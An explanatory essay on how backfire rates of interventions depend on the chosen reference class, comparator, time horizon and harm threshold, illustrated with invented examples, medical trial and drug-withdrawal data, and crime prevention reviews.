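# Base Rates of Intervention Backfire: How the Choice of Reference Class Changes the Answer

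## What a backfire rate is, and why the comparison class changes it

An intervention is a deliberate act meant to improve some outcome. Examples include a drug, a law, a grant, a change to a product or a research programme. An intervention backfires when the outcome ends up worse than it would have been without it. Anyone planning a new intervention can estimate the chance of this by looking at how often similar efforts backfired in the past. That frequency is a base rate, and the set of past cases it comes from is a reference class.

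Insurers estimate the risk of deaths and house fires from how often they happened in similar past cases. This works well because insurers have long records and what counts as a death is rarely disputed. Interventions are harder to assess this way, partly because each one belongs to several groups. A tax on sugary drinks is a tax, a public-health measure, an attempt to change private habits and a policy of one particular government, and the share of past efforts that did harm may differ in each of those groups. Two careful people can therefore find different base rates of backfire for the same proposal without either making an arithmetic mistake.

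### The parts of the definition

An intervention backfires when it leaves its intended outcome worse than the comparator would have, by at least the harm threshold, at the chosen horizon. The comparator can be no action, a placebo, or whatever people currently do. A new drug can do better than a placebo but worse than the drug doctors already prescribe, so it helps against one comparator and backfires against the other. The harm threshold is the smallest worsening an evaluator will count. The horizon is the time between the intervention and the measurement used to judge whether it helped or harmed.

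Write e(H) for the effect of an intervention at horizon H, with the signs arranged so that a positive number is an improvement over the comparator. The backfire rate of a class C, at horizon H and with harm threshold m, is

b(C, H, m) = (number of interventions in C with e(H) below −m) ÷ (number of interventions in C)

With m = 0, every worsening counts, however slight. Raising m can only lower the rate or leave it unchanged, while lengthening H or adding cases to C can raise or lower it. The comparator is easy to forget because the formula has no symbol for it.

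### Ten invented interventions

The ten interventions in the table below are fictitious, and their effects are the true ones, free of measurement error. The comparator is no action, and the units are points on some common scale of benefit. (The letters are only names: policy C and charity H have nothing to do with the C and H of the formula.)

| Intervention | Effect at 1 year | Effect at 10 years |
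|---|---|---|
| Policy A | +4 | +2 |
| Policy B | +1 | −1 |
| Policy C | −1 | +1 |
| Policy D | +2 | −6 |
| Policy E | +3 | +3 |
| Charity F | +2 | +1 |
| Charity G | +1 | +1 |
| Charity H | −1 | −1 |
| Charity I | +3 | +2 |
| Charity J | +1 | −1 |

At one year, two of the ten interventions have done harm (policy C and charity H), a backfire rate of 20%. At ten years, four have (policies B and D, charities H and J), a rate of 40%. If only harms of more than 5 points count, the rate is 0% at one year and 10% at ten years, when policy D is the only one that qualifies. The backfire rate for the same ten interventions is therefore 0%, 10%, 20% or 40%, depending on the time horizon and the threshold for harm, and a rate quoted without both conveys very little.

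A second table shows further effects of the choice of class. It sorts the ten first by who ran them and then by how well they started.

| Class | Any harm, 1 year | Any harm, 10 years | Harm beyond 5, 10 years | Sum of effects at 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20% | 40% | 10% | +1 |
| Policies | 20% | 40% | 20% | −1 |
| Charities | 20% | 40% | 0% | +2 |
| Started at +3 or better | 0% | 0% | 0% | +7 |
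| Started at +1 or +2 | 0% | 60% | 20% | −6 |
| Started below zero | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0 |

At ten years, policies and charities have the same backfire rate, two in five. But the five policies together did net harm, while the five charities did net good. One catastrophe, policy D, accounts for the whole difference. The rates don't reflect this because they count how many interventions went wrong and ignore by how much, so someone using them to choose between a policy and a charity would see no difference.

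Suppose a new charity shows an effect of +3 in its first year. The table gives two correct base rates for backfire by year ten, two in five if we class it as a charity and zero in three if we class it as a strong starter.

The choice of comparator can change the backfire rate as much as the choice of reference class can. If the money behind the five charities would otherwise have gone to a rival programme worth +1.5 at ten years, charities F and G also fall below zero, and the backfire rate rises from 40% to 80%, even though the charities themselves haven't changed.

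### Three things that go by the name of reversal

People who write about interventions gone wrong often use "reversal" for three different findings. The first is harm at first measurement, which a short trial can catch, as with Charity H. The second is a later reversal, which a short trial will miss. Policy D, for example, looked good at one year and was disastrous at ten. Of the eight interventions in the table that helped at one year, three (policies B and D, charity J) were doing harm at ten, so the later-reversal rate is 3 in 8. This rate has a smaller denominator than the backfire rate because it leaves out the two interventions that had already failed at one year. The third finding is a change from harm to help, as with Policy C, which an evaluator who stopped at one year would have counted as a backfire.

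The remaining usage concerns a practice that everyone believed to work until a good study found no detectable difference between it and the comparator. This null result can be important, and it may mean that a lot of money was wasted, but it is not a backfire, because the outcome was no worse than with the comparator. A measure that included side effects or expense might well come out negative, but that is a different outcome from the one under study. A survey of how often established practices "reverse" may combine null results with real harms, and readers can learn little about backfire from the total until someone separates them.

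### Counting noisy estimates

Evaluators can't observe true effects like those in the table. They estimate them from a finite number of patients, towns or users, so the estimates usually differ from the truth. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. An intervention that helps a little will therefore sometimes appear harmful because of chance differences in who was in which group.

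Researchers commonly count backfires in two ways despite this. A direction count includes every estimate below zero, whether or not chance could explain it. A significance count includes only negative estimates that chance is unlikely to explain, which by the usual convention means estimates about two standard errors or more below zero.

The direction count and the significance count can differ widely. Suppose a hundred interventions go through trials of the same size. Eighty help and twenty harm, each by one standard error, and the estimates scatter around the true effects in a bell curve. The true backfire rate is 20%. Each helpful intervention has about a 16% chance of an estimate below zero, so about 13 of the 80 helpful ones have negative estimates, along with about 17 of the 20 harmful ones. The direction count is therefore about 30%. Only three or four estimates fall far enough below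 zero to pass the significance test, nearly all of them from harmful interventions, so the significance count is under 4%.

Larger trials help because quadrupling the number of subjects halves the standard error, which lowers the direction count to about 21% and raises the significance count to about 10%. If none of the hundred interventions had any effect, about half of the estimates would still fall below zero, and two or three would look significantly harmful. A direction count near 50% is therefore weak evidence that half of the interventions backfire.

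Noise can also make an effect appear to reverse later. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) give the example of firms that did exceptionally well last year. On average, such firms do somewhat less well this year, because their success was partly luck and they are unlikely to be as lucky again. Statisticians call this regression towards the mean. An evaluator who selects interventions with good one-year estimates and measures them again at ten years should expect the later estimates to be lower on average, and some to be below zero, even if no true effect has changed.

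### The reference class problem

Even with one comparator, one horizon, one threshold and enormous trials, a forecaster still has to decide which past cases to count. The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in the nineteenth century with the example of John Smith, a thirty-year-old man with cancer who lives in India. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. Smith belongs to all of these groups and countless others. The proportions can all be true and still give different estimates of his chance of living another year, and considering more groups need not resolve the disagreement. Venn pointed out that statements about every member of a group don't conflict in this way. If nobody with this cancer survives five years, Smith will not survive twenty, and no other true statement about men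 or residents of India can contradict that.

The narrowest class, the people most like Smith, may contain very few people. Venn advised adding relevant attributes only as long as enough cases remain to give a stable figure. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer cases, and this trade-off has no exact solution. In the invented example, each intervention moves the rate for all ten by 10 percentage points and the rate for the policies by 20, and a class containing one policy can only have a rate of 0% or 100%. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which an insurer insists on past customers identical to Alice in every way and the class is empty.

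When one reference class contains another, the only question is how narrow a class to use. The choice is harder when two classes overlap but neither contains the other. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, saw no formal solution when statistics existed for both classes but not for their overlap. He advised gathering data on the overlap.

Roth and Tolbert illustrate the problem with a puzzle from the philosophy of law. A thousand people attend a rodeo, but only 10 paid. The attendees include 10 Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him as an attendee, 10% if we class him as a Scout and 33% if we class him as a Canadian. But these figures imply that Alfred paid, because nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians can fit among ten payers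 only if at least one is both, and only Alfred is both. Slightly different numbers would leave the puzzle unsolved, but this version supports Reichenbach, because a fact about the overlap resolved the conflict and arguing over whether Alfred is "really" a Scout or a Canadian could not have.

*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* illustrates another problem with preferring the narrowest class, using a patient called Eric. Eric has jaundice, and 80% of people with jaundice have hepatitis, so 80% seems the right figure for him. But Eric also belongs to the set made up of himself and every jaundiced person who does *not* have hepatitis. That set is narrower than the class of jaundiced people, and its rate of hepatitis is close to zero. Nobody should use it, but the rule "take the narrowest class" allows it, so there must be further restrictions on what may serve as a class.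 Someone with a view about a proposed law can do the same thing by grouping it with past laws that failed and finding a phrase that describes them all. This is usually less obvious than in Eric's case, and so harder to catch.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises for rival theories of probability as well as for frequentism, which defines a probability as a frequency in some class. On the classical theory, a probability is the share of equally possible cases that are favourable, so it depends on how one divides up the possibilities. On the logical theory, it is the support that evidence gives to a claim, so it depends on which evidence one uses. On the propensity theory, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, so it depends on which features define the set-up. Some versions do escape the problem, most clearly the purely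 subjective theory, which allows any consistent set of personal beliefs. Hájek objects that these versions give no guidance, since they leave it unclear why anyone should act on a probability. A subjectivist who adds that beliefs ought to match known frequencies must again choose the class in which to measure those frequencies.

Hájek divides the problem in two. The metaphysical question is what *the* probability of an event is, and he thinks this dissolves once one accepts that probabilities are always conditional. John Smith has no single chance of reaching sixty-one, only one chance given that he is a consumptive Englishman of fifty and another given something else. The epistemic question is which of these probabilities to act on, and Hájek concedes that it remains. For backfire, this means that nobody needs to search for the one true chance that a law will do harm, and b(C, H, m) includes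 the class C explicitly. But a legislator still has to decide which class's rate to act on.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that the reference class problem is a problem. On its account, a probability is the output of a prediction method, and a method should be judged by its calibration, meaning that over a set of cases the predicted probabilities should add up to the number of events that occur. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so a forecaster should pick one that is likely to be calibrated on the cases of interest. I find this convincing for weather forecasts and mortality tables. For a new law it seems to rename the problem, because the forecaster still has to decide which past laws show how well a method will do on this one.

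The paper's mathematics also shows how much the answer depends on the number of cases. Of all the samples of d cases that one could draw from a population, the share whose average calibration error exceeds the population's by ε or more is at most exp(−dε²/2). With ε at 0.15 and 500 cases, that upper limit is 0.4%, so past performance is a good guide. With 20 cases it is 80%, which guarantees almost nothing (the true share is lower, but the formula doesn't show by how much). Classes of interventions often have nearer 20 members than 500, and research programmes on dangerous technologies have fewer still. The result also assumes a fair sample, which published evaluations may not be.

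Roth and Tolbert show that the problem is easier to reduce when predicting for many people than for a single case. For example, two models might predict which patients will return to hospital. Both are right on average for every group that anyone has checked, but for 500 particular patients one model predicts 30% and the other 10%. The hospital can treat those 500 patients as a reference class and look at how many came back. At least one model must be wrong about them and can be corrected. Repeating this step removes the large disagreements, so two equally well-supported models cannot keep differing about a large share of the population. A company that tests thousands of changes to its website is in roughly this position, but a government considering one treaty is not. Roth and Tolbert say explicitly that the problem Venn described remains unsolved for a single case.

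### Reference class forecasting

People use reference classes despite these problems because judging a case only by its own details is often worse. Kahneman and Tversky distinguish singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out, and report that people rely on the first and neglect the second. Writers who have missed past deadlines, for example, still expect to meet the next one. Their proposed correction, now known as reference class forecasting, has five steps. The forecaster chooses a reference class, estimates the average and spread of its outcomes, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, judges how well such estimates usually predict, and moves the estimate towards the class average, by more if such estimates predict poorly. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when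 books of its type average 4,000. If he can correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, his predictability score is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

The same calculation for the invented interventions shows that the choice of class matters most when forecasters know least about the case itself. Suppose that a government plans a programme and pays a charity to run it, and its designer expects a benefit of +4 at ten years. The policies in the table average −0.2 at that horizon and the charities +0.4. If the designer's judgement scores 0.6, the corrected forecast is about +2.3 with policies as the class and +2.6 with charities, so the choice hardly matters. If the designer's judgement is worthless, the forecast is just the class average, which means harm on balance with policies as the class and good on balance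 with charities.

In 2004 the UK Department for Transport published guidance on the method, and consultants reviewing a planned tram line in Edinburgh were the first to apply it. The promoters expected the line to cost £320 million. Based on past projects, the reviewers estimated an 80% probability that £400 million would be enough. The line finally cost £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices, so the adjusted forecast was closer but still far too low. The reviewers had said that it was probably too low, because the guidance drew on projects at the point where someone had decided to build, and the tram line was at an earlier and riskier stage. They knew the reference class was a poor match but had no better one to use.

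Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that they had not systematically evaluated the procedure, and they thought some questions, such as when someone would find a cure for leukaemia, were essentially unique. People still dispute whether this kind of "outside view" reasoning deserves much weight for unprecedented things, notably in debates about AI. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that one way to widen a class that looks too small is to change the quantity being compared. The costs of development projects in different technologies can't be compared, but their percentage overruns can. A backfire rate works similarly. A vaccine and a sentencing law have no common unit of benefit, but each either made its outcome worse or did not, so both can go into one count, though that count treats −1 and −6 alike.

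Directly relevant data are always missing for long-term forecasts, they wrote, because the outcomes lie in the future. Forecasters therefore have to trade a longer horizon against a more similar reference class. Ten-year results exist only for interventions that are at least ten years old, and the newer and stranger a proposal is, the less those interventions resemble it. A forecaster who wants more similar cases has to use recent ones and settle for one-year results, which in the invented example would have missed policy D.

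## New and established medical treatments

Medicine is a good field for counting backfires because doctors have run tens of thousands of randomised trials and regulators publish what goes wrong with drugs after approval. Randomised trials assign treatments by chance, so a later difference between the groups comes from either the treatment or luck. Researchers' estimates of the backfire rate range from about 1%, the share of new American drugs later withdrawn as unsafe, to just under 50%, the share of new treatments that did worse than the established one in publicly funded trials. Both figures are sound, but they are based on different treatments, comparators, time horizons and harm thresholds.

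### New treatments against established ones

*New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012), a Cochrane review, examined how often new treatments outperform established ones. Researchers publish good results more readily than bad ones, so counting only published trials would make new treatments look better than they are. To avoid this bias, the review included only complete series of trials registered at or before their start, whether or not the results were published. Four series met these conditions, with a total of 743 publicly funded trials and 297,744 patients.

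The new treatment did better in slightly more than half of the trials and worse in slightly less than half. The average gain was small, with a pooled ratio of 0.91 for the trials' main outcomes and 0.95 for deaths, where 1 means no difference and a lower number favours the new treatment. The results clustered almost symmetrically around no effect, and few new treatments were much better than the established ones.

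This is a backfire rate of almost 50% if every worsening counts, however slight. But the comparison is with the established treatment rather than with no care. The pooled ratio was 0.79 in the trials that compared the new treatment with a placebo or no treatment, and 0.92 in those with an active comparator, though the difference could be due to chance. Even a placebo trial rarely shows what happens without any care, because doctors usually give the placebo on top of standard treatment.

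The near-even split also depends on which treatments get into trials. A randomised trial is ethical only when nobody can be confident which treatment is better. If doctors are sure the new drug works, they shouldn't give half their patients the old one, and if they are sure it doesn't, they shouldn't give it to anyone. Medical ethicists call this uncertainty "equipoise", and the committees that approve trials look for it. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Dent and Raftery, 2011) cites a survey in which most members of one such committee said they would approve a trial if the new treatment had a 40% to 60% chance of success.

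Suppose a hospital has 300 new treatments. Earlier research suggests that 100 will almost certainly beat current practice, 100 will almost certainly lose to it, and 100 could go either way. Only the uncertain 100 can go into trials, and about 50 of them will beat current practice. If better laboratory work raised the number of near-certain winners from 100 to 200, the success rate in trials would still be about 50%, because the extra winners would never enter a trial. The success rate therefore depends on the rule for entering trials as well as the quality of the treatments.

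Djulbegovic and colleagues favour this explanation, and they note that the split hardly changed over five decades in which medical knowledge grew enormously. They attribute the small advantage of new treatments to researchers' efforts to develop something better. If researchers could predict the winner with 80% confidence, they argue, most doctors and patients would refuse random assignment, and the trial system would probably collapse. The evidence can't rule out the possibility that researchers are poor at telling good treatments from bad ones. Under either explanation, it would be a mistake to carry the 50% over to fields without such an entry rule, like legislation, where a law may pass even though everyone involved is certain it will work.

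The sample also covers under 1% of all randomised trials, and the two cancer series supplied 726 of the 807 results on main outcomes. It contains no commercial trials, where new treatments appear to do better. The reviewers cite an earlier analysis of published trials in which the new treatment came out ahead in 56% of those funded by governments and non-profit bodies and 74% of those funded by companies. *Treatment Success in Cancer* compared 50 trials by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline with 84 by a publicly funded Canadian group. The new treatment was significantly better in 42% of the company's trials and 25% of the public ones, and significantly worse in 2% of the company's trials and 6% of the public ones. Companies may choose better candidate drugs and run their trials more carefully. They may also choose weak comparators, which would lower the backfire rate without making any drug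 better.

### The same trials with a stricter count

Dent and Raftery sorted the results of 85 comparisons, from 51 trials funded by a British public programme, into six categories, so readers can count both how many results went in each direction and how many were statistically significant. They set these beside 654 comparisons from cancer trials funded by the US National Cancer Institute.

| Result | British programme | US cancer trials |
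|---|---|---|
| New treatment significantly better | 19% | 27% |
| Inconclusive, leaning to the new treatment | 18% | 13% |
| No important difference in either direction | 22% | 2% |
| Too uncertain to say anything | 24% | 33% |
| Inconclusive, leaning to the established treatment | 13% | 18% |
| Established treatment significantly better | 5% | 7% |

In the British trials, the new treatment had the better result in 52 of the 85 comparisons. The backfire rate is 39% if all of the other 33 results count as backfires, and 5% if only the four statistically significant ones do.

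A British trial compared short-term counselling for depression with ordinary care from a general practitioner. After a year, the patients who had counselling scored 1.18 points worse on a depression scale, with a margin of error from 1.56 points better to 3.92 points worse. The trial's designers had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 3.5 points would not matter. Counselling backfired if any worse score counts, but not if the difference must be statistically significant or at least 3.5 points. Because the margin of error extends past 3.5 points, counselling could still have done harm large enough to matter.

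The table shows that when a trial detected a difference, the new treatment was better about four times in five (16 of 20 cases in Britain and 176 of 221 in the American trials). Much of the near-even split between new and established treatments therefore comes from differences too small for the trials to detect.

### Estimates with the wrong sign

van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, measured how noisy medical trials are. They took one effect estimate and its standard error from each of 23,747 trials in Cochrane's database. From these they worked out the spread of the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the true effect divided by the standard error. The median ratio, ignoring the sign, was 0.84. That corresponds to a power of 0.13, meaning that a typical trial had a 13% chance of a statistically significant result given the true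 effect of its treatment.

Researchers usually plan trials to have 80% or 90% power to detect the benefit they hope to see, but most treatments provide less benefit than that.

A low signal-to-noise ratio also makes an estimate more likely to point in the wrong direction. At the median ratio of 0.84, about 20% of estimates do. The share rises to 36% at a ratio of 0.37, the 25th percentile of trials, and falls to 4% at 1.72, the 75th percentile.

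An average over all the trials follows from the distribution that van Zwet and colleagues fitted. They described the true ratios as a mixture of four bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations τ of 0.64, 1.38, 2.18 and 5.56, in proportions of 32%, 31%, 30% and 7%. For any one of these curves, the share of estimates with the wrong sign is

w = arctan(1/τ) ÷ π

This gives 32%, 20%, 14% and 6% for the four curves, with a weighted average of about 21%. On this model, about one in five estimates in Cochrane's trials has the wrong sign.

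How much this distorts a direction count depends on the true backfire rate. If that rate is b, and a share w of estimates have the wrong sign in both groups, the direction count will be

d = b(1 − w) + (1 − b)w

When the true backfire rate b is 50%, the apparent rate d is also 50%, even if a fifth of the individual verdicts are wrong, because as many helpful treatments look harmful as harmful ones look helpful. When b is 10% and the share of wrong verdicts w is 20%, d is 26%, more than double the true rate. Applying the formula in reverse would lower the 39% from the British programme to about 31%, but this rests on the shaky assumption that those trials were as noisy as the average Cochrane trial.

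Van Zwet and colleagues ignored the sign of each estimate because it depends on which treatment someone happened to list first, so their data don't show b itself.

Significant results are much less likely to have the wrong sign. In *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020), van Zwet and Gelman examined 178 late-stage trials comparing a treatment with a placebo. They estimated that a result just reaching significance, at 1.96 standard errors from zero, had about a 3% chance of pointing the wrong way. The distribution for Cochrane trials of all kinds implies about 7%. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) accounts for researchers reporting only some of their results. For one published result 2.22 standard errors from zero, it estimates at least a 90.7% chance that the sign is right.

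But at 13% power, a significance count would miss about seven in eight harms of typical size. It would also exaggerate the harms it catches, since van Zwet and colleagues found that an estimate that just reaches significance typically overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7. The 5% and 7% in the table above therefore probably underestimate how often new treatments are worse at all, and the direction counts probably overestimate it.

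### Established practices that fail a test

Trials of new treatments can stop a bad treatment before it spreads. Other trials test what doctors already do, and some of these have uncovered serious harm. Doctors used to give heart attack survivors drugs that steady the heartbeat, believing this would save lives, until a placebo-controlled trial found that the drugs increased deaths. Experts also advised parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs to prevent choking, and large studies later found that this raised the risk of cot death.

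These famous cases may be exceptional. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) estimates how common such failures are from every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 reversed it, 138 reaffirmed it, and 79 were inconclusive. This result is usually reported as a 40.2% failure rate for established practices, but the same 146 reversals give quite different rates with other denominators.

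| Denominator | Number of articles | Share that were reversals |
|---|---|---|
| All original articles | 2,044 | 7.1% |
| Articles on any medical practice | 1,344 | 10.9% |
| Articles testing an established practice | 363 | 40.2% |
| The same, with a clear verdict | 284 | 51.4% |

The 10.9% figure is a poor guide to the risk in established practice, because its denominator includes 981 articles on new practices, which by definition could not be reversals. The choice between 40.2% and 51.4% depends on what the inconclusive articles would have shown with more data. None of the four figures describes medicine as a whole, because researchers have more reason to test a practice they doubt than one that obviously works, and journals choose which studies to publish. New practices beat current ones in 77% of the articles that tested them (756 of 981), a much higher share than in the registered trials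 Djulbegovic and colleagues counted. The journal's preference for striking results may partly explain the difference.

For the study of backfire, the definition of a reversal matters even more than the denominator. Prasad and colleagues counted a practice as reversed when it was found to be no better than a lesser treatment, such as a cheaper or simpler one, so their reversals include null results as well as harms.

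Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) continued the work in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They covered the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. This time they counted only randomised trials, and they removed 19 apparent reversals that a later systematic review had contradicted. This left 396 reversals among 3,017 trials, or 13%. Excluding the 1,373 trials of new practices, the rate was 24% among the remaining 1,644 trials of established practice. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals, and the rest had inconclusive reviews or none.

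Many of the reversals were probably null results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues classed a trial as negative if it missed its main goal or did not show that the practice was statistically superior on an outcome such as survival or quality of life. With power as low as van Zwet and colleagues found, some effective practices will fail that test by chance. For example, the list includes nicotine patches for pregnant smokers because 9.4% of the women with patches quit smoking, compared with 7.6% with a placebo, a difference too small to rule out chance.

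They also published summaries of 20 reversals, which give some idea of how many involved harm. In four, the practice did measurably worse on something it was supposed to improve:

- Machines that give chest compressions after a cardiac arrest. Only 3.1% of patients left hospital with good brain function, against 7.5% when paramedics pressed by hand.
- Wearable fitness trackers for people on a weight-loss programme, who lost 3.5 kg with them and 5.9 kg without.
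- Eye implants for internal inflammation, which led to poorer sight after seven years than drugs that act on the whole body.
- Bypass surgery on a beating heart. In one trial, patients had a 28% higher risk of death within five years than those whose surgeons used a heart-lung machine.

Most of the other 16 found no detectable difference. In a typical example, 18 of 276 elderly people who wore hip protectors had fractures, as did 20 of 285 who didn't. Some treatments did not worsen the intended outcome but caused other harms. Compression stockings after a stroke left the rate of blood clots in the legs unchanged, at about 10%, but 5% of the patients who wore them had adverse effects, compared with 1% of those who didn't. A sleeping pill was no better than a placebo and worse than cognitive behavioural therapy, so whether it backfired depends on which comparison is used.

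If one in five reversals involved harm to the intended outcome, the backfire rate among trials of established practice would be about 5% rather than 24%. This is only a rough guess, since Herrera-Perez and colleagues chose their 20 examples for variety, not at random. It is close to the 5% and 7% that Dent and Raftery's method gives for new treatments.

The 20 entries in the list are trials rather than practices, so beating-heart surgery appears twice. The second trial was about twice as large as the one in the list above and found no difference between the two kinds of surgery in a combined measure of death, stroke and other complications.

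A newer tally, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found fewer reversals, with 64 among 1,542 randomised trials (4%) published in leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. Only 495 of the trials tested established practice, so the comparable rate is 13%. Most of the 64 reversals had no later meta-analysis to confirm or contradict them.

Side effects need a separate count. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022), in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, sampled 1,567 treatments that Cochrane reviewers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. They found statistically significant evidence of harm for 127, which is 8.1% of all the treatments but 22% of the 577 for which the reviews had measured harm. The 8.1% figure is right only if none of the unmeasured treatments were harmful. The 22% figure is probably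 too high for treatments in general, if reviewers look for harm mainly where they expect it. Howick and colleagues also found that reviews seldom reported harms for non-drug treatments, so some of these may look safe only because their harms weren't measured.

### Drugs after approval

Researchers can count drug regulators' safety actions without repeating any trials. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, it had recorded 123 safety events after approval: three withdrawals, 61 new or stronger boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and 59 safety communications (public notices about a newly found risk). Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017)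 reports that these events affected 32% of the drugs over a median follow-up of 11.7 years.

If only withdrawals count as harm, the rate is 3 in 222, or 1.4%. If any of the three events counts, it is 32%. Neither is strictly a backfire rate. A drug with a new warning may still do far more good than harm, and the warning may help doctors avoid prescribing it to patients it would hurt. Withdrawal is closer to a judgment that a drug's harm outweighs its benefit, but it misses drugs that do slightly more harm than good without anyone noticing.

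Similar counts for other groups of drugs show the same gap between thresholds.

| Drugs | Withdrawn | New or stronger boxed warning | Any safety event counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new US drugs, 2001–2010 | 1.4% | not available per drug | 32% |
| US cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | 3.8% | 11.5% | 69.2% |
| US drugs for rare diseases, 1999–2018 | 0% | 14.5% | 69.2% |
| New European drugs, 2001–2010 | 2.7% | not counted | 28.6% |

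The cancer figures come from *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, which covers 52 drugs that the FDA approved early on preliminary evidence. The rare-disease figures come from *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*. Both totals in the last column are high mainly because they include ordinary label changes, such as an added precaution, which Downing and colleagues left out. The withdrawal rates are all low, but they rest on very few drugs. Two of the 52 cancer drugs were withdrawn, or 3.8%, and one more withdrawal would raise the rate to 5.8%. *How safe are new drugs?*, a larger Canadian count, reports 22 withdrawals among 528 drugs approved from 1990 to 2009, or 4.2%, 19 of them for safety reasons.

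The European row also shows that a rate can depend on who reports the harm. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* covered 185 drugs in four countries. The French regulator issued at least one safety communication for 50 of them, and the Spanish regulator did so for 21. A researcher with only Spanish records would therefore have found less than half as many drugs with a problem as one with only French records.

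Harms are found late because the trials before approval are small and short. The Hospitalist, citing the Downing study's researchers, reports that most trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 2,000. If a trial gives it to 500 people, there is a 78% chance that none of them will develop liver failure. If a million people then take the drug, about 500 will develop it.

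In the Downing study, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years, and 31% of drugs had a safety event within ten years. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study, which estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of receiving a new boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years. Half of the new warnings came more than seven years after the drug's introduction, so a seven-year follow-up would have missed them.

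## Crime prevention programmes

The best record of harm from crime prevention programmes comes from researchers who pool evaluations, because nobody licenses the programmes or keeps a register of those that go wrong. The Campbell Collaboration publishes systematic reviews of social programmes, much as Cochrane does for medicine. *When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) used 15 of these reviews to count how often programmes increased crime.

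Welsh and Rocque chose reviews of programmes for individual children, families and offenders, and left out programmes for places such as city centres. The reviews covered 574 studies with 645 separate effects on crime, and every study had a comparison group. They called an effect harmful if people in the programme offended more than the comparison group and the difference was statistically significant. If a study had several follow-ups, they used the last one.

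By this standard, 22 of the 645 effects were harmful, or 3.4%. Another 232 (36%) showed significantly less crime, and 391 (61%) showed no significant difference, which fits the general finding that most social programmes have small effects. Each harmful effect came from a different study, so about one study in 26 (3.8%) found harm.

### What a direction count would show

The 3.4% is a significance count, close to the 5% and 7% that Dent and Raftery's method gives for medical trials. Welsh and Rocque do not say how many of the 391 null results leaned towards harm, so the direction count could be anywhere from 3.4% (if none did) to 64% (if all did).

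We can make a better guess by assuming that the effects, each divided by its standard error, follow a bell curve. The curve with 36% of results above +1.96 and 3.4% below −1.96 has a mean of about 1.3 and a standard deviation of about 1.8, which puts 23% of results below zero. Sampling error accounts for a standard deviation of 1. Removing it leaves true effects with a standard deviation of about 1.5 (the square root of 1.8² − 1²), and about 19% of them are below zero. On this model, nearly one programme in five backfires, more than five times the published figure. The estimate is rough because a single bell curve is a crude description of 15 different kinds of programme.

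### Which programmes did harm

| Programme | Studies | Effects: less crime | Effects: no significant difference | Effects: more crime | Studies finding harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scared Straight (prison visits) | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 28.6% |
| Follow-up visits after domestic violence calls | 10 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 20.0% |
| Boot camps | 32 | 4 | 34 | 5 | 15.6% |
| Court-ordered treatment for domestic violence | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 10.0% |
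| Sentences outside prison | 23 | 11 | 14 | 2 | 8.7% |
| Drug treatment in prison | 55 | 27 | 24 | 4 | 7.3% |
| Drug courts | 154 | 71 | 78 | 5 | 3.2% |
| Anti-bullying programmes in schools | 53 | 34 | 47 | 1 | 1.9% |
| Seven other kinds, including mentoring and parent training | 230 | 83 | 168 | 0 | 0% |

Boot camps, which put offenders through military-style discipline, and drug courts, which supervise addicted offenders through treatment, had the most studies showing harm, with five each. But researchers had studied drug courts almost five times as often, so a much larger share of the boot camp studies showed harm. The bell-curve method gives a direction count of about a fifth for drug courts and about a half for boot camps.

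If boot camps had no effect on crime, about half of the 43 estimates would still fall on each side of zero, but only about one would be statistically significant in each direction. The actual numbers were four and five, so some boot camps may have reduced crime while others increased it. Differences in what the comparison groups received may explain part of this. In some studies of juvenile boot camps, the comparison group received extra drug counselling and schooling while the boys in the camps did physical exercise.

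The row for sentences outside prison also depends on the comparator. Welsh and Rocque treat the sentence outside prison as the intervention and count two harmful effects. If prison were the intervention, the 11 effects that favoured the other sentences would count as harmful instead, and the total number of harmful effects across all programmes would rise from 22 to 31.

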